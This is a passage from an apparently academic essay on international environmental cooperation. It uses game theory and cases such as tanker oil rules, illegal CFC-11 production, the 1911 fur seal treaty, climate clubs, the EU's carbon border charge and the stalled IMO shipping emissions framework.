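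All three limits are hard to police. Aircraft and naval patrols can look for slicks, but they have to catch the ship in the act. If they find one exceeding 60 litres per mile, only the state where the ship is registered can prosecute. The limit on total discharges is easier to check in principle, because a tanker that arrives to load with perfectly clean tanks must have dumped its washings. But the oil-exporting states are responsible for that inspection, and they have little reason to delay a customer's ship over oil dumped outside their own waters.

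The second rule concerned equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so ballast never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil from the cargo instead of with water. Large tankers built before 1980 had to have one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 had to have segregated tanks, and those built later had to have both.

Most shipping states opposed the equipment rule, which required segregated tanks. These tanks added $5 million to a ship's price and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and brought the owner no economic benefit. Owners could meet the discharge limits by handling the washings carefully, which could save $17,000 worth of oil a voyage. Oil companies had helped to draft the limits and supported them. Anyone predicting compliance from cost or industry support would have expected owners to obey the discharge limits and evade the equipment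 rule.

*Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994) shows that tankers discharged far more oil than the limit governments had agreed on in 1969. In oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977, the companies' own tankers still discharged about three times the limit on average, even after large reductions. Independent operators, who ran two-thirds of the fleet, discharged about thirty times the limit, or roughly 200 tons on the average tanker's voyage. The limit did not enter into force until 1978, so these discharges exceeded an agreed standard that was not yet legally binding. The gap between the two groups makes economic sense because the oil belonged to the companies, which gave independent operators less financial reason to save it.

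For the equipment rule, the article's figures for 1991 are as follows.

| Tankers built | Required equipment | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Segregated tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

Owners might have installed crude oil washing anyway, since it recovers oil that they or their customers can sell. Owners had no such reason to pay for segregated tanks. The figures for ships built from 1980 on are therefore the best evidence that the rule changed what owners did.

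Mitchell gave several reasons for the difference. An inspector in any port can see whether a ship has the equipment, even long after the owner decided whether to install it, but a discharge at night in mid-ocean leaves nothing to inspect a week later. The sanction was also credible, because a port state could detain a ship without help from the country of registration, and a detained tanker earns nothing. Enforcement was cheap because governments added the new checks to inspections already carried out by them and by the private classification societies, which certify ships as seaworthy for insurers.

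The fourth reason is that the system prevented most violations instead of punishing them. A captain can discharge illegally just by opening a valve, but an owner who wants an illegal tanker needs a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and none of them gains much by taking part.

High compliance with an equipment rule does not guarantee cleaner water, because a crew can have the right tanks and still pump oily waste overboard. But the National Academies estimate that discharges from tankers' cargo washings had dropped to about 36,000 tons a year by the 1990s, from a million tons or more in earlier decades. Higher oil prices probably caused some of the drop, since they gave everyone a reason to waste less.

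Rules on discharges are still hard to enforce when ships dump oil from their engine rooms. Satellite images from 2014 to 2019 showed more than 90,000 slicks from ships, of which crews or officials had reported 474, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Only 0.5% of 90,000 Oil Slicks Reported* (2025). Governments often fail to follow up on what satellites detect. European Union countries check fewer than half of the possible spills that the EU's own system detects, and confirm pollution in 7% of cases. Ships carry separators to clean the water from their engine rooms, but a crew in a hurry can bypass them, whereas segregated ballast tanks are part of the hull and crews save no time by leaving them unused.

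### Is this reciprocity?

The equipment rule solved the sanctioning problem, but hardly in the way the repeated game describes. Port states detained ships that broke the rule, and no government answered a violation by letting its own tankers discharge more oil. Detention punished only the owner at fault and did little harm to the port state. Most of the time, no punishment was needed. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) described the rules as a structure that coerced compliance, mainly by preventing violations, and that made use of differences in what states wanted and could do. Governments that cared about oil on their beaches gained the legal right to act, while the others could stay passive.

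Reciprocity may still help sustain the enforcement arrangement itself. A government that lets other states detain its ships gets the right to detain theirs, and it might withdraw if others abused the arrangement. But Mitchell's comparison does not test this, because both rules rested on the same bargain between the same states and only one of them worked. His evidence supports the part of the 1985 argument that concerns institutions, and suggests that a good institution can work with very little reliance on reciprocity.

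It is less clear how widely the lesson applies. It works best where a few visible pieces of equipment determine how much a source pollutes, as with scrubbers on power stations or catalytic converters on cars. Foreign inspectors can also detain a tanker, because it has to visit foreign ports to do business, but they have no such power over a coal plant in another country.

### The return of a banned gas

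Trichlorofluoromethane, or CFC-11, destroys ozone, and manufacturers once used it widely to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required production for nearly all uses to end worldwide by 2010, and governments reported almost no production after that. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as this stock ran down.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's atmospheric research agency, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen. Their stations in remote places measure the concentration of the gas, which fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. Annual emissions must have risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or 25%, after 2012 to explain the change. Changes in the winds could explain only part of the slowdown. The difference in concentration between the northern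 and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a northern source, and air reaching the station in Hawaii carried CFC-11 along with other gases typical of eastern Asia.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source of the increase in CFC-11 emissions. They used measurements from stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, islands that often receive air from the Chinese mainland. Combining these with wind models, they estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tons a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. They could not say where the rest came from because few stations elsewhere were well placed to detect regional emissions. By then, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, had spoken to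 Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal substitutes.

No other party retaliated, whether by resuming CFC production or by imposing trade sanctions on China. At their meeting in November 2018, the parties asked the treaty's scientific and technical panels to investigate, and called on governments to find and stop illegal production. China inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and announced it would expand its monitoring.

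Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues found in 2021 that the global total had dropped by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tons, close to its average for 2008–2012. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tons from their 2014–2017 level. New foam still holds some of the illegally produced gas and will leak it for decades, but the researchers thought the ozone layer's recovery would not be substantially delayed.

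Publicity probably deserves some of the credit for the fall. But Park and colleagues also tracked two related chemicals that factories release when they make CFC-11, and these had declined one or two years earlier than CFC-11 itself. Production therefore seems to have fallen during 2017 and 2018, while the first *Nature* paper appeared only in May 2018. China was already tightening enforcement of its environmental laws in those years, which may have closed some of the factories before foreign governments knew about them.

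The case fits the 1985 argument in one respect, because the protocol's standard was so clear that nobody disputed that new production was a violation. It fits less well in two others. First, the production was missing from governments' reports, the treaty's own source of information. Scientists whose stations were not part of the treaty's compliance procedure found it about five years after it began. That delay is as long as Kyoto's accounting period, which was too long for Tit for Tat to deter a government with an annual δ of 0.9. Second, the violators seem to have been firms breaking Chinese law, not a government that had weighed the gains from defecting. The other parties therefore treated the matter largely as a failure of domestic enforcement, which is closer to the managerial view of compliance than to the repeated game.

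### The realist objection

Realists in international relations hold that anarchy makes states worry above all about their security. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that Axelrod, Keohane and others had therefore misdescribed what states want. They had assumed that a state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco thought that it also fears its partner will gain more, because today's partner may use the difference against it later. He wrote a state's utility as

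U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k, which is greater than zero, measures how much it minds a gap.

Suppose a deal would bring A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 4. A values the deal at 2 − 2k, where k is the weight A puts on the gap between the two gains. If k is greater than 1, A turns the deal down, although it would be better off in absolute terms. Even an equal bargain becomes harder to enforce, because a state that cheats now values its lead over the other state as well as the higher payoff. In the two-state game of the earlier sections, k = 1 raises the value of cheating from 5 to 10, and the δ that the grim trigger requires rises from 1/2 to 7/9.

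Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this effect is strong between two states but weakens quickly as the number of states grows. If A and B make their deal in a world of ten states, and the other eight gain nothing, the nine states other than A gain 4/9 on average. If A compares itself with that average, it is ahead and values its gain of 2 at more than 2, however large k is. A state that refuses unequal bargains will fall behind as others make them.

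A shared atmosphere complicates this reply, since a country that cuts its emissions helps its rivals whether or not they cut theirs. In the ten-country example, where a cut costs 4 and brings 1 to each country, a country that defects alone gets 9 while the others get 5. If any defection ends cooperation for good, states comply when δ is at least 1/3. With k = 1, the threshold rises to 0.54. With 190 such countries, the same change in k raises the threshold only from 0.02 to 0.04, because the gains from full cooperation grow with the group while the defector's lead over the others stays at 4. Snidal's conclusion therefore holds if states believe that a defection would end cooperation permanently, which is a generous assumption.

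However, the average may be the wrong comparison, because American governments worry much more about China's position than about that of the other 190 or so states. Where two large rivals produce a big share of emissions, their relations may look more like Grieco's two-state case.

John Mearsheimer made a broader attack in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (winter 1994–95). He argued that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to suit themselves, so institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. On this view, when a treaty seems to work, strong states would have brought about the same result without it.

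Keohane and Lisa Martin answered in 1995. They accepted that power and interests shape institutions, which Keohane had never denied, but asked why governments would put so much effort into institutions if institutions made no difference. They also argued that concern about relative gains can make institutions more useful, because states that fear others will gain more need reliable information about who is gaining what, and institutions can provide it. They added that how much relative gains matter depends on circumstances, such as how many major states are involved and whether military technology favours attack. Their question about effort is fair but doesn't settle much, because governments also spend time on symbolic gestures.

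### Telling the two views apart

In a review of research on compliance, Simmons observed that realist and functionalist accounts overlap more than their advocates suggest. Both imply that powerful states will get much of what they want from a treaty, so finding that they do does not help us choose between the accounts. More useful evidence would come from cases where power and interests stayed the same while the institution changed, or the reverse.

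In an earlier paper, *Intentional Oil Pollution*, Mitchell (1993) traced nearly forty years of the tanker regime's history and found that the rules became much stronger when leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which was far more powerful and cared far more about the problem. Shipping states accepted the equipment rule largely to avoid a more expensive American proposal for double hulls. A realist would expect both results. But American power backed the whole treaty, including its discharge limits, and tankers obeyed the equipment rule and the discharge limits to very different degrees. American power therefore helps to explain why there was an equipment rule, but not why that rule was so much easier to enforce.

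Between 2012 and 2019, the balance of power hardly changed, but governments learned more about CFC-11 emissions. If China responded to the discovery, information mattered independently of power. But production had started to fall before the discovery became public, which weakens the evidence for this. A realist could add that CFC-11 was worth little to China as a whole, so the government gave up almost nothing by stopping production.

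If concern for relative gains drives environmental bargaining, a government should resist a treaty more strongly when it favours a military rival than when it favours an ally at the same cost. If cost and free riding matter instead, who gains more should make little difference. Another test is whether a regime lasts after power shifts. Keohane argued in 1982 that a regime that provides good information creates demand for its own continuation and can outlast the distribution of power that produced it. The Paris Agreement without the United States is now such a case, but it would count against Mearsheimer only if it changed what the remaining parties do, rather than merely keeping them meeting.

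The main obstacle to such tests is that states choose their institutions. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, uses the example of the Montreal Protocol and the convention on trade in endangered species. Only a few factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could smuggle a protected animal. This difference makes the ozone treaty easier to enforce, but it also influenced the monitoring and enforcement that states wrote into each treaty. A researcher who finds that the ozone treaty worked better therefore can't easily tell whether its design or the nature of the problem explains why. If the problem completely determined the design, the institution would have no independent influence, as realists argue.

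Mitchell proposed comparing agreements that deal with nearly the same problem, such as those for different high-seas tuna fisheries. If states facing the same problem have written different rules, the problem cannot have determined which rules they chose, so researchers can compare how much each set of rules changed the fleets' catches.

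## Trade restrictions, payments and links between issues

A government can aim a tariff or a payment at a single country, but its carbon dioxide emissions affect every country. Governments that want to change a polluter's behaviour therefore often offer or withhold something unrelated to pollution, a practice called issue linkage. Responding to pollution with a tariff is extrinsic reciprocity, while responding with more pollution is intrinsic reciprocity.

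In the ten-country example, a cut costs the country making it 4 and brings 1 to each of the ten, so a country that defects alone saves 4 and loses 1. It does better to make its cut if the other nine can impose tariffs that cost it more than 3 in total. The nine keep making their own cuts while they impose the tariffs, so the punishment does not harm the climate. But tariffs also raise prices in the countries that impose them, and each of the nine would rather leave them to the other eight. Linking trade to emissions therefore makes it easier to punish only the defector, but it may not give any country a reason to do so.

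### Exchange, blackmail and the larger relationship

Axelrod and Keohane saw that linkage could make agreements possible where no single issue offered both sides a gain. Suppose A would gain 5 and B would lose 3 if B cleaned up a river, and B would gain 4 and A would lose 2 if A let B fish in its waters. Neither state would make its concession for nothing, but if they trade concessions, A gains 3 overall and B gains 1. The best example in the symposium was the Washington naval treaty of 1922. Japan, Britain and the United States agreed on battleships partly because they were also bargaining over trade with China, fortifications in the Pacific and Japan's claims to former German territory.

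Linkage can also do harm. Oye had distinguished "backscratching" from "blackmailing", and Axelrod and Keohane illustrated both with a debtor country. A debtor that would otherwise default is backscratching when it offers to keep paying in return for easier terms, an exchange that may help both sides. A debtor that would hurt itself by defaulting is blackmailing the banks when it threatens to default unless they make concessions. Axelrod and Keohane borrowed the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that someone who makes a promise gives something up when it works, whereas someone who makes a threat does so when it fails. They admitted that backscratching and blackmailing are hard to tell apart in practice, since an outsider rarely knows what the debtor would have done otherwise.

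Contextual linkage, as the essay calls it, occurs when a more important relationship affects a bargain, even though nobody offers or threatens anything on a second issue. The United States, Britain and France settled a monetary dispute in 1936 partly because all three were worried about Nazi Germany. Their preferences about exchange rates may not have changed, but they had become less willing to quarrel over them.

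### Who harms whom

In 2001 Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach asked when states choose each kind of arrangement, starting from who causes the harm and who suffers it. When every state does both, as when several fleets overfish the same sea, each can threaten to resume the harmful activity, and states tend to write narrow agreements that rely on reciprocity within the issue. When some states cause the harm and others suffer it, this kind of reciprocity is useless because the victims can't retaliate in kind. A country at the mouth of a river, for example, can't send its sewage upstream.

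The victims then have to use incentives from outside the dispute. Mitchell and Keilbach expected strong victims to coerce the polluter with sanctions and weak ones to pay it. The Netherlands, for instance, suffered from salt that French potash mines released into the Rhine. Under a 1976 convention, the Dutch agreed to pay 34% of the cost of reducing it, more than the 30% France was to pay. Whaling began as a problem among whaling nations, which regulated one another's catches. Once the United States and others had given up whaling and wanted everyone else to stop, they no longer had catches of their own to bargain with. But American law allowed the president to restrict fish imports from countries that undermined the whaling rules.

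Victims have reasons to dislike both paying polluters and coercing them. Payment rewards the polluter and may encourage others to pollute, or threaten to, in the hope of being paid. Coercion damages relations and risks retaliation. The theory fits the three cases Mitchell and Keilbach examined (whaling, the Rhine and the ozone layer), but they chose these cases to illustrate it. A fair test would need cases chosen for other reasons, and a measure of strength that did not depend on knowing who had ended up paying.

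### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands and spend most of the year at sea. In the early twentieth century, the main breeding grounds belonged to the United States (the Pribilof Islands) and Russia (the Commander Islands), and Japan held a smaller one on Robben Island. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the seals in open water, which was wasteful. Many of the seals they shot sank before the crews could retrieve them, and many were females whose pups then starved on shore. On land, hunters could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females.

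Estimates vary, but the Pribilof herd fell from perhaps two million animals in the 1870s to between 100,000 and 300,000 by 1911. The United States had tried to exclude foreign hunters from the Bering Sea but lost its case before an arbitration tribunal in 1893. Some members of Congress proposed killing the whole herd if hunting at sea did not stop, a threat close to blackmail in the essay's sense.

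A ban on hunting seals at sea would have increased the total catch, but on its own it would have benefited only the countries that owned the breeding islands. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) therefore combined a ban with payments in skins in their 1911 treaty, so that Canada would benefit without sending out ships. They prohibited their citizens from hunting seals at sea in the North Pacific, except for indigenous people using traditional methods. The United States and Russia each agreed to give 15% of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another 15% to Japan, while Japan gave each of the other three 10% of its own smaller harvest.

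Paying Canada and Japan in skins gave them a stake in the herd's recovery, because their income rose with the harvest. Each country also stood to lose its yearly share of the land catch if it let its sealers go back to sea, so the owners could punish it without harming the herd or any other party.

The treaty also had to deter outsiders, since a captain could register a ship in a fifth country and keep hunting. The parties agreed not to import sealskins taken at sea, and required official marks on skins taken on land. London was the centre of the fur trade, so with Britain in the treaty, an outsider would have struggled to sell its catch.

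The herd grew to between 1.5 and 2 million by about 1950. The treaty was only partly responsible, because the United States also stopped commercial killing on its own islands for five years from 1912 and managed the harvest more carefully afterwards. But the herd could hardly have recovered if fleets had kept shooting females at sea. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because there were only four parties, the islands had clear owners, and officials could inspect every skin. Japan gave notice in 1940, complaining that the seals ate too many fish, and the treaty lapsed the following year. Japan's relations with the other parties had changed even though the treaty's design had not, and this kind of contextual linkage can destroy cooperation as well as support it.

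### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty also combined payments with trade restrictions, on a much larger scale. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. In 1990 the parties agreed on a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the industrial countries' deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries with low consumption received an extra ten years.

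The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the original agreement was worth to the United States, counting mainly the skin cancer deaths it would prevent over more than a century. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| The US acts alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a country that acts alone ends up worse off. According to these estimates, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent by acting alone. The figures depend on debatable assumptions about distant deaths and the value of preventing them, but the conclusion would hold even if the agency had overstated the benefits sixtyfold. American behaviour also supports this conclusion. In 1978, nine years before the protocol, the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans, although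 most other producers did not.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989 by more than the protocol then required, in a pattern consistent with governments acting in their own interest. Some of these cuts may have anticipated the treaty, however, so we cannot infer from them what would have happened without it. Britain and France resisted strong controls in 1986 and 1987, and accepted them only as the evidence linking CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole became hard to dispute. The main producers seem not to have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma over their own emissions once they understood the damage, though some were slow to understand it.

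Poorer countries had less reason to join. They used few CFCs, expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators, and had more urgent uses for their money. China and India declined to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined, which both did by 1992. The parties also acknowledged in the amended protocol that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on rich countries providing the money, which ties each side's effort to the other's.

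Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argued that the payments shifted the problem of cooperation to the rich countries. These countries needed little persuading to give up CFCs, but each would have liked the others to pay the developing countries. The payments could therefore bring in developing countries only if something kept the rich ones paying. Barrett thought that payments alone do almost nothing to increase the cooperation that states can enforce, even though the fund is known as one of the treaty's successes.

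The trade restrictions changed the incentives in another way. The parties had banned trade in the controlled chemicals with outsiders, and they later extended the ban to imports of certain products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. Barrett noted that such sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do, even when supplying the public good is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

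In the ten-country example, suppose that trade between any two countries is worth 1 to each of them, and that members of a treaty make the cut and refuse to trade with outsiders. A country that stays out always gets 9, because each new member gives it 1 through cleaner air and takes away 1 in trade. If m other countries have joined, a country that joins gets m + 1 from the cuts, loses 4 by making its own cut, and gets m from trade, a total of 2m − 3. If no others have joined, it would get −3, so it stays out. If six others have joined, it gets 9 either way, and if all nine have, it gets 15 by joining. Universal membership and no membership are therefore both stable, and once seven countries have joined, the rest gain by joining too.

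A rule on when a treaty enters into force can help get past this tipping point. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after eleven states, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so no early member had to give up trade for a treaty that hardly anyone had joined.

The parties to the real treaty also lost fairly little by imposing the restrictions. In the example, each member loses 1 in trade for every outsider, so it has a reason to cheat on the ban. But the real parties were giving up these chemicals anyway, and their manufacturers did not want competition from factories that had moved abroad to escape the rules. Governments hardly ever had to apply the restrictions against a determined outsider, so their effect is hard to measure. The trade rules were a major consideration for South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, when it joined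 in 1992. Wagner's estimate that trade relationships shortened the time to ratification by 11% suggests a modest effect on the average country's timing, but it doesn't show how many countries would otherwise never have joined.

Innovation by industry made the treaty cheaper to carry out. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. It then had good reason to support international limits, because customers would pay more for substitutes only if they could no longer buy CFCs. Electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs, and some saved money. These innovations explain much of the treaty's success, but they are not a separate cause, because companies looked for them largely in response to the prospect of controls.

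The low cost of action compared with the damage probably explains most of what the rich countries did about their own emissions, but it does not explain why nearly every other country joined. The fund and the trade rules are more likely explanations for that, although they arrived within a few years of each other and nobody can say with much confidence how many members each brought in. Few governments see climate change the way the EPA saw ozone depletion. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage to the world and a country suffers a tenth of it, cutting that ton is worth only $2.50 to the country itself, so whether it makes a cut that costs more than that depends on what other countries do.

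### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club that would use tariffs to give countries an incentive to join. Each member would ensure a minimum carbon price at home and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 countries and regions, using carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Each region joined if it would be better off inside, given who else had joined.

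With no tariff, the model produced no stable club that did much more than its members would have done separately, consistent with the small coalitions described earlier. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent was enough for nearly every region to join. At $50 the club needed a higher tariff, and at $100 some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why higher carbon prices are harder to enforce with tariffs. Suppose a country emits a billion tons a year and would cut 100 million tons at a price of $25 a ton. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and the last costs $25 a ton, so the average is $12.50 and the total is $1.25 billion. At $50, the country cuts twice as much at twice the average cost, for a total of $5 billion. At $100, the total is $20 billion. Suppose also that the country sells the club $200 billion of goods a year and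 bears half the cost of any tariff. A 3% tariff then costs it $3 billion, which is enough to make it join at a price of $25 but not at $50. The tariff would have to be about 5% at $50 and about 20% at $100.

Nordhaus preferred a flat tariff to a charge on the carbon in each product. The flat tariff is simpler. It is also a heavier penalty, because a carbon charge would miss most of a country's emissions, which come from things it doesn't export, such as electricity for its own homes. Sanctions can hurt the countries that impose them, but a large buyer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers will cut their prices somewhat to keep its business. In the model, club members often gained from imposing the tariff on non-members.

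The model leaves out retaliation, though, and an outsider can use the same reasoning to put a tariff on the club. If both sides impose tariffs, their gains largely cancel and both lose from reduced trade. A lone outsider would still suffer more than a club containing most of the world economy, but a club of two or three medium-sized countries would suffer more than the outsiders and might break up before it grew. The club therefore needs several of the largest economies from the start, and these are the hardest countries to recruit.

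Trade law is another obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings and not to discriminate between one another. They may make exceptions to conserve natural resources, and the WTO's judges eventually accepted an American ban on shrimp imports that depended on whether foreign crews had used nets that drowned sea turtles. But a tariff on coffee or toys from a country with no carbon price does not depend on how they were made. Nordhaus accepted that governments would have to change the law, but countries that expected to pay the tariff would have a say in that change.

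Governments might also not go through with trade restrictions. They would have to penalise allies as well as rivals, perhaps for years, while their own importers complained. A tariff that slightly benefits the national economy in a model may still antagonise a country the government depends on for defence.

### The European Union's border charge

No one has set up the kind of club Nordhaus described. The closest existing scheme is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), which took full effect on 1 January 2026 after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. According to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), it covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers pay roughly what an EU producer would pay for the same emissions, less any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid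 at home.

Suppose making a ton of steel releases two tons of carbon dioxide, the EU's carbon price is €80 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the producer has paid €30 per ton at home. When the charge applies in full, the importer owes 2 × (80 − 30) = €100 on each ton of steel. Under the rules adopted in 2023, the charge starts far below this level and rises to it by 2034, as the EU withdraws the free permits it gives its own manufacturers.

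Unlike a club tariff, the charge depends on the emissions from making each product. A steelworks with low emissions pays less than one with high emissions, whether its country has left the Paris Agreement or kept every climate promise. The EU presents the measure as a way to stop production from moving to places with weaker rules, not as a punishment, but it also gives foreign governments an incentive to price carbon. In the example, if the exporting country raises its own carbon price to €80, its treasury collects the €100 that would otherwise have gone to Europe.

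On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to extend the charge to 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium, starting in 2028. The governments and the parliament still have to adopt the deal formally. The extension would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year (EUbusiness, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026), or from about 5% to 11% of the roughly €2.4 trillion of goods the EU imports annually.

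Trading partners have objected to the CBAM from the beginning. Medinilla (2026), in *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, called it one of the EU's most persistently divisive policies and reported repeated complaints from India and South Africa that Europe had imposed it unilaterally. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU blocked Russia's first request for a WTO panel of judges in July 2026. A member can block such a request only once, and the WTO set up the panel on 25 September. India reserved the right to take part as a third party, according to Business Standard's *India reserves third-party rights in Russia-EU CBAM trade dispute in WTO* (2026).

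The EU has a reasonable legal case for its carbon border charge. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* finds the charge broadly compatible with WTO law, but criticises it for neglecting the principle in the climate treaties that countries have different responsibilities according to their circumstances. A WTO ruling may not settle much, because the organisation's appeal body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

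India has bargained as well as protested. Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Includes Comprehensive Work Plan To Address Carbon Tax Concerns* (2026) reports that India's trade agreement with the EU includes a work plan on the EU's carbon border charge. Britain will introduce its own border charge in 2027 and has recognised India's new carbon market. Indian exporters may therefore be able to deduct carbon costs they have paid at home, if they can prove what they paid, according to Open Magazine's *India’s Carbon Market Wins Recognition* (2026). Supporters of border charges hoped for this response, but India had its own reasons for creating a carbon market, and it is too early to say how high a price that market will set.

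The United States obtained a concession on the EU's carbon border charge as part of a much larger bargain over American tariffs. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in how it applied the charge. In Axelrod and Keohane's terms, the larger relationship shaped the smaller bargain, and it favoured the United States, which had more to withhold.

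### Shipping and sanctions against an agreement

In 2025 the United States went further and threatened sanctions against countries for supporting an environmental agreement. The agreement concerned shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The draft set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. A ship would pay $100 for each ton it emitted above the stricter limit, up to the looser one, and $380 for each ton beyond that. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

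The framework would have amended MARPOL, the same treaty that governs oil from tankers. MARPOL's members can enforce its rules on any ship that enters their ports, including ships from countries outside the treaty. American shipowners trading abroad could therefore have had to pay even if their government had rejected the rules. A state has little reason to stop others from making an agreement if it can free ride on it, but the United States could not be sure of doing so here and therefore had a stronger reason to prevent the framework's adoption.

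In August 2025 a State Department spokesperson told reporters that the US government was preparing "tariffs, visa restrictions, or port levies" in case the plan succeeded, according to E&E News' *Trump threatens to use tariffs to derail global climate measure*. On 10 October, days before the vote on adoption, the administration published a longer list of threatened measures. The Pacific news service PINA reported that these included barring ships from American ports, restricting visas for their crews, charging extra port fees and imposing sanctions on officials who promoted such policies. Saudi Arabia then moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

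These threats resemble the sanctions in Nordhaus's club, except that the penalty falls on countries that join. They were also more credible than threats made to protect the environment usually are. The administration had already raised tariffs on most of its trading partners that year, so few governments could assume that the cost would deter it. The vote went its way, so it never had to bear that cost, just as in Schelling's remark about threats.

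The size of the effect is harder to judge. Adoption required two-thirds of the votes, while postponement needed only a simple majority, so a government with doubts could choose delay without rejecting the plan. Some of the 57 had opposed the framework all along, and others may have wanted time to settle details. But the ministers already knew in April what the framework would cost their shipowners, and the main thing that had changed by October was what the United States might do to them.

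In London in the first week of December 2026, governments postponed the decision a second time. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists the EU, China, Brazil and the small island states among those still backing the plan. The opponents, led by the United States and Saudi Arabia, were fewer but would not change their position. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), Arsenio Dominguez, who heads the IMO, said that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out later. An organisation that prefers consensus gives a determined minority more power than its votes alone would.

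Delegates agreed instead on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief describes as weaker. It replaces the two limits with one, which would split in two at an unspecified date, and leaves the targets undecided. It would also allow a company whose ships missed the target to invest in cleaner shipping, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Gao reports that the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and that ships would have to comply from the start of 2030. Negotiations on the text will resume in April 2027, and it may not win enough votes either.

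Mitchell and Keilbach explain how victims of pollution get polluters to stop, by coercion if they are strong and by payment if they are weak. They did not anticipate this use of linkage, in which a strong state used coercion to keep others from regulating. The weakest victims also have nothing to pay with. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, said after the December meeting that it might take "the fight elsewhere", including to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The court can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia has accepted it for disputes in general.

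## Compliance, depth and enforcement

States seem to obey most of their environmental treaties, but this is weak evidence that they can cooperate without a government above them, because compliance only measures what a state does against what the treaty requires. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons of a pollutant today and would emit 80 million in ten years without any treaty, because its old factories are closing. If it joins a treaty with a limit of 85 million tons, it complies without doing anything, so the treaty has neither depth nor effect. If the limit is 50 million and the country gets down to 60 million, it has broken the treaty but emits 20 million tons less than it would have without one. Judging the two treaties by their violations would therefore wrongly favor the first.

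Even full compliance won't solve a problem if the rule is wrong. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites the whaling convention, whose members kept to their quotas while whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. The whaling commission set its Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", each worth one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. Whalers could fill the quota with any mix of species, so they hunted the largest whales first and turned to smaller ones as the large ones became scarce. By the early 1960s the fleets could not find enough whales to fill their quota.

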